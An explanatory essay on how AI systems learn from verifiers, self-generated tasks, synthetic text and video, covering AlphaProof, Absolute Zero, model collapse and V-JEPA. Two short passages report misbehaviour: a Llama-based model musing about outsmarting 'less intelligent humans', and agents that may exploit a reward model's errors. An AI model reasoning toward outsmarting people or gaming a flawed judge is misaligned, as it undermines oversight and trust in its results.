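Mathematics has no opponent, but a proof checker can do much of what the rules of a game do. AlphaProof uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. In this game, the position is what remains to be proved, and a move is one step of a proof. Lean rejects invalid steps and returns the new position after valid ones. AlphaProof succeeds when nothing remains to be proved.

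Suppose AlphaProof must prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, so it must find a whole number k for which 2m + 2n = 2k. If it proposes k = m + n, Lean can confirm that the two sides are equal, but AlphaProof gets no reward for an invalid argument, even a persuasive one.

Every chess game starts from the same position, but a program that learns to prove theorems needs a large supply of different problems. Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that they used a language model to translate about a million problems, which people had written in ordinary language, into roughly 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. Mistranslations were still useful because AlphaProof, their theorem-proving program, could try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

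AlphaProof's network also learned from a lot of human content before reinforcement learning began. It was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then trained on about 300,000 human-written proof steps from Lean's mathematics library.

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It solved three of the six, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the threshold for a gold medal. AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. During those days it generated variants of the problem and continued to train on them.

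General language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI surpassed these results at the 2025 Olympiad, where they reached gold-medal scores. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people graded them. AlphaProof is still a useful example of learning from a verifier, because Lean checked every proof during training.

Lean can confirm that a proof of a formal statement is correct, but it can't check whether the statement means what somebody intended. For example, a translation might leave out the condition that a number is positive and make a hard problem trivial. Experts therefore translated the Olympiad problems by hand, so people were still responsible for the questions even though Lean could check the answers.

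### Absolute Zero and tasks that a model writes

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to remove people from the writing of questions too. They trained a language model to invent programming exercises and then solve them. Each exercise has three parts: a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, the input is 3 and the output is 7. The model can practise on this in three ways:

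- It gets the program and the input, and has to predict the output.
- It gets the program and the output, and has to find an input that produces it.
- It gets several inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program.

A Python code executor acts as the verifier. It runs each program that the model proposes and records the output. It rejects programs that fail, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice. After the model attempts the exercise, the executor runs the necessary code again to check the answer. For the second kind of exercise, any input that produces the right output counts as correct.

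As a solver, the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. As a proposer, it gets a reward that depends on how often it can solve its own exercise:

r = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1; r = 0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

Here s is the share of attempts that succeed. An exercise the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves in six earns 0.25. Exercises it always or never solves earn nothing, because it would learn little from them. Wrong answers and answers in the wrong format incur further penalties.

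The team started the process with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The model wrote all the other exercises. Each score below is a model's average across three coding tests and six mathematics tests, with coding and mathematics weighted equally. A model's size is its number of parameters (adjustable settings).

| Starting model | Parameters | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
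| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter Coder model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its exercises were about code. This is good evidence that training with exact checks in one domain can improve performance in another.

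It is weaker evidence about learning from nothing, because all five models, like Olmo 3 RL-Zero, had already been pretrained on a huge amount of human text and code. The size of the gain also depended on the starting model. Llama 3.1 gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a rival method that used problems written by people. The ordinary Qwen2.5 model ended at 46.8, almost the same as the 46.7 scored by the version that Alibaba, its developer, had trained to follow instructions. So the exercises may have mostly brought out abilities that the models already had from pretraining, as the experiment with 13 adjustable numbers also suggested.

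Training the model to write better exercises made only a small difference. When Zhao and colleagues had the ordinary Qwen2.5 model propose exercises but trained it only to solve them, its final score fell by 1.4 points. Removing two of the three kinds of exercise lowered the score by 3.5 points.

The researchers also reported an "uh-oh moment". While working on an exercise, the model based on Llama 3.1 wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The team saw several such worrying passages and concluded that these systems would still need oversight. A few odd sentences are poor evidence that a model has a hidden goal, especially since human text contains many stories about machines that outsmart people. But training did not discourage such reasoning, because the reward depended only on exercises and answers.

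### Whether the gains last

On tests similar to its exercises, the smallest Coder model in Absolute Zero seemed to level off after about 200 training steps. The two larger ones were still improving, so the paper does not establish how long a model can keep improving by this method.

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues released later in 2025, suggests one reason progress might slow. It uses two copies of a language model, one to write mathematics questions and the other to answer them. It has no code executor to check the answers, so it treats the most common answer from several attempts as correct. As the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%. The model was increasingly being trained on its own mistakes, which is a general danger of using unverified model output as training data.

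*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that could generate, change and test its own rules of thumb. Its successes depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Ren and colleagues argue that today's self-improving agents still need robust ways to evaluate and verify their own changes. A proof checker meets this need in formal mathematics, and a code executor meets it for simple programs, but neither can check an arbitrary claim about the world.

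### Play without an exact score

Two more recent experiments used environments where success was harder to define. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, plays three-dimensional video games using the screen image and a virtual keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind built it on its Gemini language model and first trained it on recordings of people playing, with descriptions of what they were doing.

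SIMA 2 could then practise in a new game without further human recordings. A Gemini model suggested tasks, and a reward model estimated how well SIMA 2 had done them. DeepMind used the results to train the next version, which succeeded at some tasks that earlier versions had failed. This extends Absolute Zero's approach to a much richer environment, but with a less reliable check. A code executor can establish a program's correct output, whereas a model that watches a video of an agent gathering wood can misjudge whether it succeeded, and the agent may learn to exploit the mistake.

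In *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported an experiment with no assigned tasks or rewards. They put 13 copies of an agent called Eko on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. Each agent was a coding assistant based on Claude Opus 4.7. It received written descriptions of the island and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The instructions described Eko as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning.

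Every hour, the island returned to its original state and the agent began a new session with only its files, including its notes on what it had done and learned. The agents built towers, climbed hills and invented versions of bowling and basketball. They also ran experiments. One agent noticed that blocks seemed to travel unusually far when it threw them during a jump. It guessed that a block inherited the thrower's velocity and predicted that throwing while falling would shorten the flight, which a test confirmed.

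Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 identical agents that had never been on the island:

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest point, the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
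| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The notes explain at least part of the difference. At the start there were only enough cubes for two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough produced more. When the researchers deleted every mention of this technique from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks did not change. Six agents had also learned to throw in mid-jump, which the island's designers did not know was possible. Deleting mentions of this from one agent's notes increased the time it needed to get a block onto the Spire from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

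Some of the agents' notes were wrong. One agent wrote that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Removing this belief made it better at building tall towers. Another agent concluded that the ring flew far because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation included no aerodynamics. The island's physics determined the result of every action, but nothing checked whether the agents had interpreted those results correctly. With AlphaProof, Lean checked the conclusion itself.

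The experiment therefore supports the idea that an agent can choose its own trials and learn useful things from them. It doesn't show that free play works better than directed practice, since no group spent 30 hours on set exercises. The agents also started with skills learned from human data. Their underlying model, which did not change during the experiment, had already learned how to plan, test an explanation and write notes. Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026), a French news report on the study, notes that it had not yet been peer reviewed. According to the report, the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu of the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed but wanted more evidence about the cognition behind the behaviour.

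### What people supplied

The systems avoided different human contributions. All of them ran on chips and power that people provided.

| System | Content | Labels or ratings | Tasks and environments | Goal or reward | Machines and sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | None | None | Board games with exact rules | Winning | Chips |
| MuZero | None | None | Board games and Atari games, run by ordinary software | Winning or a high score | Chips |
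| AlphaProof | Code, mathematical text and formal proofs | None in reinforcement learning | Lean and about a million problems | A proof or disproof that Lean accepts | Chips |
| Absolute Zero | Pretraining text and code, plus one starter program | None in the new stage | Python and three kinds of exercise; the model wrote the exercises | Correct answers, and exercises of suitable difficulty | Chips |
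| SIMA 2 | Gemini's training data and recordings of people playing | Descriptions of the recordings; later scores came from a model | Video games; Gemini suggested the practice tasks | Completing tasks, as judged by a model | Chips and simulated screens |
| Eko | Claude's training data | Those used to train Claude | The simulated island | No reward, but instructions to be curious | Chips and simulated sensors |

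The programs that used no human content all learned games with a fixed score. The others worked in broader domains and started with a model that had learned from human data. That data may not have been necessary, since developers already had pretrained models and little reason to use extra computation to avoid them. Minimo, a small research program from 2024, started with only the axioms of simple areas of mathematics, such as arithmetic, and learned to propose and prove statements without any human proofs. It got much less far than AlphaProof.

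### Cheap trials and exact checks

Most of these systems had two advantages that are hard to find in the open world. The first was a huge number of quick trials. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess during training, at about 1,400 per second. If each game had been a one-minute task for a robot, the training would have taken one robot 84 years, or a thousand robots about a month. More machines can help a lot, but they can't make an individual trial faster. This matters because self-play improves in rounds, and the network has to learn from some games before it can play better ones. If a learner needed a full growing season to test a crop, a million fields would give it more results each season but would not let it start the next round any sooner.

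The other advantage was that results could be checked exactly. In AlphaZero, the rules of the game always determined who had won, and Lean never accepted an invalid proof step. Even Absolute Zero had to exclude programs whose output varied by chance, because the executor could not easily check answers about them. Its test could still miss some of these, since a program that gave an unusual output 1% of the time would pass two runs about 98% of the time. Most of the physical world is less predictable than such a program. A patient who sleeps better after following a health assistant's advice might have slept better anyway, so a single result cannot show whether the advice helped.

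A superintelligence might depend less on these advantages. It could learn more from each trial, or build its own world model and practice mostly inside it, as MuZero did. But MuZero could correct its model by playing millions of real games, and a search that relies on an inaccurate model may choose actions that work only in the model.

Domains where answers can be checked exactly are large and valuable, and include much of mathematics and some of programming. Absolute Zero provides evidence that skills can transfer between the two. A system could perhaps become far better than people at both with little new human data, then use those skills to design instruments and plan experiments. It would still have to wait for the results, and it could not use a proof checker to verify its assumptions about the physical world.

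## Experiments with text made by machines

A proof checker cannot check essays, news reports or most of the other text that language models learn from. Developers who ran out of human text could still train each new model on unchecked text written by the previous one, but they would risk model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety in the original data. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the models produce nearly the same thing every time.

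### How variety disappears

A very simple model is enough to produce the effect. Suppose the original data are the heights of adults, with a mean of 170 centimetres, a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and therefore a variance of 100. The model is a bell curve, or Gaussian, which has only two settings, its mean and its variance. Each generation works as follows:

1. Take n random heights from the previous generation's curve.
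2. Calculate the mean and variance of those n heights.
3. Make a new curve with that mean and variance, and throw the heights away.

The simplest formula for variance averages the squared distances from the sample's own mean. The result is usually a little too small, because the sampled heights lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. On average, each generation keeps 1 − 1/n of the variance, so after k generations

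E[σₖ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵏ · σ₀²

With 100 heights per generation, the expected variance falls by 1% each time. After 100 generations it is about 37, giving a standard deviation of about 6 centimetres. If the mean has not moved, the share of people within 10 centimetres of it has risen from 68% to 90%, and the share taller than two metres has fallen from about 1 in 740 to fewer than 1 in 2 million.

Statisticians usually correct the formula by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The average variance across many separate runs would then stay at 100, but a typical run would still lose about 1% per generation. A rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original variance, so random percentage changes that average zero still shrink it over time. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on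 recursively generated data* that if the sample size stays fixed, the variance shrinks towards zero with probability 1, even with the corrected formula.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) includes simulations of this process with 100 samples per generation, and a version for yes-or-no outcomes. If a coin lands heads 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 flips will include no heads. A model that copies the frequencies from those flips will then never produce heads again. A rare word can similarly vanish from a language model's output, although real models usually leave some probability for words missing from the latest sample.

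Shumailov and colleagues describe two sources of error besides sampling. A model may be too simple to represent the data, and training may fail to find the best settings. Each generation of models passes these errors on to the next.

### The first widely noted result

In July 2024, Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* the first result on model collapse to attract wide attention. They further trained OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each 64-token passage from the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations.

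The team measured the models' perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between, so lower is better. When the team kept none of the original articles, the models lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the models got only slightly worse.

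The text itself got obviously worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with a muddled but relevant description of churches. The ninth-generation model wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity roughly doubled.

This is good evidence that collapse can happen in language models, but the experimental conditions made collapse more likely. The models generated text using beam search, which searches for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual ones. Developers would also have little reason to throw away the human data they already had.

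### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if developers keep the original data when they train on machine-written text. They trained small language models on 470 million tokens of children's stories, then had each model write a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on those plus all the earlier data. Error on the original kind of story rose with each generation when they used only the new stories, but stayed level or fell when they kept the earlier data.

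They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If c is the error of the first model, the error after n generations is

replacing: c · n

accumulating: c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ c · π²/6

After 100 generations, replacing the data each time multiplies the error by 100, while accumulating it multiplies the error by only 1.63. When data accumulates, each new batch is a smaller share of the total. The tenth batch, for example, is a tenth of the data, so its noise moves the model a tenth as far as it would if it replaced the data, and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

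Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore increased the amount of synthetic text in each generation without keeping the original stories. The models still got worse, but more slowly. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) proved in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that when each model learns only from its predecessor's output, the sample must keep growing to prevent collapse, and must grow faster than linearly if the estimates are unbiased.

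In the heights example, each generation typically loses about 1/n of the variance, where n is the sample size. If the sample sizes are 100, 200, 300 and so on, the losses of 1/100, 1/200 and 1/300 add up without limit, though very slowly. If the sizes are 100, 400, 900 and so on, the total loss never reaches 2%. A superintelligence with a lot of computing power could therefore preserve most of the variety in its first dataset, but it could not recover what that dataset had missed.

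Accumulation worked less well for pictures. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, and the error still rose slowly when they kept all the data. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer had details such as glasses. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) addresses this kind of partial loss with a way to forecast the chance that a model's coverage of a rare group will fall below a chosen fraction of its original level.

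Researchers still disagree about how much real data is enough. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model of language and found that training on synthetic data alone inevitably leads to collapse, but that mixing in real data can prevent it if the synthetic part stays below a maximum. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a more pessimistic finding by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse can persist even in mixtures, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" for error that grows without limit, so a model that gets somewhat worse and then levels off has not collapsed in their sense.

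### Choosing which text to keep

Another way to prevent collapse is to check the synthetic data before training on it. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 right. A perfect verifier would keep only those 200. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would keep 180 right and 80 wrong, so 69% of the training data would be correct, up from 20% without checking. If it accepted half of the wrong answers instead, only 31% would be correct.

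*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) supports this idea with a theoretical argument and three experiments, in which a reasonably good verifier was enough to prevent collapse. It also reports that Llama 2, a language model, could select from its own output a training set that made the next model better than the original. Nothing outside the original model checked the selection, so it must already have had some ability to recognise good text that it did not reliably use when writing. A small mathematics model failed to improve in a similar test.

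Poor selection can be worse than none. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) warns that choosing text by a model's own confidence, or by similar quality scores, often speeds up the loss of variety. In the heights example, suppose each generation discards the 5% of heights that are least likely under its curve. The variance then falls by about 24% per generation instead of 1%, and only 6% of it remains after ten generations. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that, for linear regression, the result depends on the verifier's bias, how strictly it filters and the amount of synthetic data.

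### How much synthetic text to mix in

Most uses of synthetic text in pretraining are less extreme than repeatedly training models on their own output. Developers often have a model rewrite human web pages in clearer language or turn them into questions and answers. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares mixtures containing 0% to 100% synthetic text, with the rest from Common Crawl. For clear rewrites, mixtures with about 30% synthetic text had the lowest error at every scale tested. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in smaller experiments towards 30% in larger ones. Synthetic textbooks helped mainly at larger scales.

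These percentages are approximate, because the main search included 20% and 50% but nothing in between. They also understate the human contribution, since a rewritten page still contains what a person wrote.

The children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used also came from humans only indirectly. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the "original" stories, and models with under 10 million parameters learned to write simple, coherent English from them.

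### Sequences with no human content

A few teams have removed all human content from the first stage of training. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passed random data through random computations and trained a model to predict the output. In theory, such data can approximate the range of programs that Solomonoff induction considers. Models first trained on it later learned faster from real data and generalised better.

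Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained a language model to predict sequences of tokens generated from grids of 12 by 12 cells. Each cell is in one of ten states, and a small neural network with random settings determines how it changes in response to its neighbours. The program runs the grid for many steps and converts it into a sequence of tokens. Every sequence follows a different rule, so the model has to work out the rule from the earlier steps.

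The team trained models on 164 million of these tokens before training them on ordinary text or code. On web text, mathematics and code, the models ended with perplexity about 4% to 6% lower than models that skipped the first stage, and they reached the same performance up to 1.6 times faster. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, that speed-up implies that about 61 billion tokens were enough to match ordinary training on 98 billion. Gains on reasoning tests were mixed. With 32 attempts per problem, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

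The benefit came mostly from the attention layers, the parts of a model that find relevant information earlier in a sequence. Lee and colleagues discarded the settings that represent individual tokens, because the grid tokens had no connection to words. The model kept a general ability to find earlier patterns and continue them.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) found similar benefits from even simpler data. Practice on matching brackets raised one model's accuracy at finding an item in a long list from 10% to 98%. In larger experiments, models practised tasks such as sorting numbers and removing duplicates. After 2.1 million tokens of this practice, a model reached the usual performance on web text with 55% of the usual data. It saved about 295 million tokens but still needed about 360 million. In an earlier test on simple tasks, shuffling the tokens in the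 practice sequences removed the benefit, so their order mattered.

### The dispute over the savings

Later studies disagree about whether these savings are real. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) gave each method the same total computation. Spending part of it on brackets, cellular automata or other synthetic sequences never beat spending all of it on human text, even when the team had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them many times.

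They also reproduced a 5.4% improvement from cellular automata when they used the original random starting values for the model's token settings. Smaller starting values improved ordinary training enough to close the gap. With extra computation for the synthetic stage, some benefit remained at 50 million and 100 million tokens of text, but none at 1 billion. The models also lost what they had learned from the synthetic data once training on text began.

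Stern and colleagues found another problem with earlier comparisons, such as the one in which Lee and colleagues reported that a first stage of cellular automata beat a first stage of human text. Previous studies restarted part of training between the stages even when both used text, and this restart made the text-only model worse.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with larger models. It tested bracket sequences with three model sizes and four mixtures of training data. The average score on ten benchmarks rose by at least 0.6 points in nine of the twelve combinations. A model with 3 billion parameters needed at least 21 billion fewer tokens. The improvement seemed to come from better retrieval of distant information, not from a head start in grammar, and it collapsed when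 the later training data contained no web text.

The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Yamaguchi and colleagues mostly measured benchmark scores and did not claim lower prediction error, Stern and colleagues' main measure. Yamaguchi and colleagues also used only one method of choosing the starting values and ran most configurations once. The single runs matter because *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports that gains from artificial languages depend heavily on the particular training run. Stern and colleagues did not test models above 881 million parameters, so they may have missed a benefit that appears at larger scales.

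| Experiment | Largest model | Most text or code used afterwards | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | 98 billion tokens | Up to 1.6 times faster |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 10.5 billion tokens | 14% to 45% of the data |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 7 billion | 100 billion tokens | At least 21 billion tokens at 3 billion parameters |
| Stern and colleagues | 881 million | 50 billion tokens | None at equal computation |

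Lower prediction error may not improve a model's understanding of language much. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial grammars, cellular automata, piano music or protein sequences before training them on English, Dutch and Chinese. With the best of these sources, models reached the usual error with about 60% of the usual number of tokens, but their scores on language tests barely changed. Extra English text worked much better than any of these sources.

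Even in the experiments with favourable results, nobody has replaced human text with these sequences. But the tests favour human text because they mostly measure how well a model predicts it or answers questions about it, and a bracket sequence contains no information about what "Paris" means. A system that didn't need human language might do better with such data than these experiments suggest, although it would still need some way to learn facts about the physical world.

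### What the model did not already have

Information theory sets a limit on what a model can learn about the world from its own writing. Let W be the state of the world, D the data a model trained on and S the text it then writes without any other input. If I measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

For example, if a model has never had any information about a village's population, it can still write a thousand articles that mention a figure, but a model trained on those articles will learn nothing about the true population from them.

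A verifier, such as the code executor in Absolute Zero, avoids this limit because its results do not come from the model. Human records can also provide a check, but then the system still depends on people.

Searching can make a system more capable without any new facts. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, since the rules of Go determine which moves are best but no player can work out all their consequences at once. Lee and colleagues make a similar argument about cellular automata, whose simple rules produce patterns that a model of limited size cannot calculate directly and has to learn to summarise.

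Neither a search nor a proof checker can supply a missing measurement. Suppose a model writes 1,000 descriptions of how an untested alloy will behave at high temperature. A program can reject those that contradict known physics and calculate what the others imply, but if several remain, a person or machine has to heat the alloy to find out which is right.

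## Experiments with video, simulators and robots

A camera can supply measurements that a model's own writing lacks, and people have already recorded an enormous amount of video. Models can learn a lot about motion from this video without captions or labels. They have been less successful at using this knowledge to control robots, which still depend heavily on human demonstrations and simulators that people build.

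### Predicting hidden parts of a video

A model can learn from video by predicting the pixels in a hidden part of it. This works badly when the future is uncertain. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. If training penalises the squared error of each pixel, the best prediction is a faint ball on both sides, even though the real ball will end up on only one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and the founder of AMI, argues that a model should instead predict an abstract summary of the scene, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Such a summary could record that a dropped bottle will fall without specifying where every droplet will land.

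Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested this idea at Meta on more than a million hours of video. Their model learns as follows:

1. A program divides a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. A neural network called an encoder converts the visible blocks into lists of numbers, known as representations.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses these to predict the representations of the hidden blocks.
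4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and produces the representations that the predictor should have produced. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

The quantity that training reduces is

‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y) ‖₁

where x is the clip with blocks hidden, y is the full clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks the positions of the hidden blocks. Ē is the slowly changing copy, whose settings are a running average of E's earlier settings. Without some safeguard, the encoder could give every clip the same representation, which would make prediction perfect and useless. Training never adjusts Ē directly, and this helps to prevent the problem.

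The finished encoder was especially good at recognising motion. It identified hand actions in short clips with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for the best rival the team tested. It also helped predict what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. Out of thousands of possible actions, the correct one was among its five best guesses about 40% of the time. Accuracy fell for predictions further ahead. In both tests, the team froze the encoder and trained a small extra network on labelled examples, so human labels were still needed to turn the encoder's representations into answers.

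Increasing the training collection from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by only one percentage point. Using a model with about three times as many parameters added another 1.5 points.

### Who filmed the video

The model saw no captions during this training, but people had chosen nearly everything it saw.

| Source | Content | Amount | Share of training samples |
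|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | People handling objects | 168 hours | 5.6% |
| Kinetics | Human actions | 614 hours | 18.8% |
| HowTo100M | YouTube tutorials | 134,000 hours | 31.8% |
| YT-Temporal-1B | General YouTube videos | 1.6 million hours | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 1 million images | 25.0% |

General YouTube videos made up more than 90% of the hours but less than a fifth of the training samples. Assran and colleagues set each source's share of the samples by hand. They also filtered the general videos, keeping scenes that resembled those in smaller collections assembled by other researchers. A model trained on the filtered scenes scored 1.4 points higher than one trained on the unfiltered videos, which was more than the model gained from the larger collection.

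People also make choices before the video reaches a developer. Someone who films a tutorial points the camera at the important object, shows the steps in order and usually leaves out the hours when nothing happens. A system with its own cameras would have to make these choices itself.

### From watching to moving a robot arm

A model trained only on video cannot predict what its own actions would do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of robot recordings. Each clip came with the position of the robot's gripper in every frame, and the team calculated the gripper's movements from these positions. The predictor learned to predict the representation of the next image from the current image and a movement. The training data did not include the purpose of a movement or whether it succeeded,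 but people had steered the robot by remote control (teleoperation).

The resulting world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, controls an arm by planning. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result. A program then generates 800 possible movements and uses the model to predict the result of each. It takes the movements whose predicted results are closest to the photograph, generates 800 more similar to those, and does this ten times in all. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture and the planning starts again. Each movement covers at most about 13 centimetres and takes 16 seconds to plan.

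The team tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories that did not appear in the Droid data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, which copies human demonstrations. Octo was trained on more than a million robot recordings and then on all of Droid, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC used only about 23,000 robot recordings.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
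| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Carry a cup to a position | 75% | 15% |
| Carry a box to a position | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

This is some evidence that ordinary video can replace a lot of robot data. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of video, because Octo also chooses movements differently and doesn't spend 16 seconds on each one. There were also few trials, so a score of 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Moving a box scored higher than grasping one, even though it includes grasping, which suggests that chance or differences between the set-ups affected the results.

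The amount of video alone cannot explain the results. The team also tested Cosmos, a model that generates future video frames and was trained on 20 million hours of video. After further training on Droid, it took four minutes to plan each movement and failed every attempt to pick something up and put it elsewhere.

People did more than operate the training robot by remote control. The researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. For the longest tasks, they also gave the model photographs of two intermediate stages and a fixed number of movements for each. Without this help, the model would have had to plan much further ahead, and its errors grow as it bases predictions on earlier ones. If each predicted step had a 98% chance of being accurate enough, the chance that all 50 steps in a chain were accurate enough would be only 36%.

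Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) later reported in *V-JEPA 2.1* that a new version of the encoder raised the success rate for grasping with a real robot by 20 percentage points. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) describes the failure of this family of world models to capture velocity, another limitation that may be more basic, and confirms it on officially released versions. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately, and a single sharp picture of a rolling ball does not show which way the ball is going. The paper's fix, which represents position and motion separately, also improved planning.

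Human video can also teach robots behaviour that is missing from their demonstrations. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) compared its model with Physical Intelligence's robot models π0 and π0.5. When π0 and π0.5 failed to grasp an object, they did not open the gripper and try again, because none of the robot demonstrations showed this. VLA-JEPA did try again, having also learned from videos of people, who often do so. The paper argues that the model only had to learn when to make another attempt, not any new physics. The video was therefore useful partly because it showed people solving a problem.

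### How much a child sees

LeCun often supports learning from video by comparing a young child with a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain roughly 2 megabytes per second, the child has received

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

In 2026 LeCun estimated that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which The Next Web says would take a person about 400,000 years to read. He concludes that a child learns how objects behave from as much raw data as the largest language models use, and without labels.

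The comparison depends heavily on its assumptions. In an earlier version, quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun assumed that the child took in 20 megabytes per second and that the model was trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. With those figures, the child had about 50 times as much data as the model, instead of the same amount.

A more serious objection is that most of what a child sees is redundant. A wall looks almost the same from one moment to the next, and a child sees the same few rooms for thousands of hours. If 99% of the visual data is redundant, about 10¹² bytes remain, or 1% of LeCun's figure for text. Text is also redundant, but probably much less so.

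According to notes by Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, LeCun accepts that video is more redundant but says that this redundancy makes it useful for learning by prediction. This is correct up to a point. A model can predict the hidden part of a picture only if that part is related to the visible part. Television static has no redundancy, so it contains a huge number of bits but nothing to learn. But the number of raw bytes is therefore a poor measure of how much a child or a model can learn from them.

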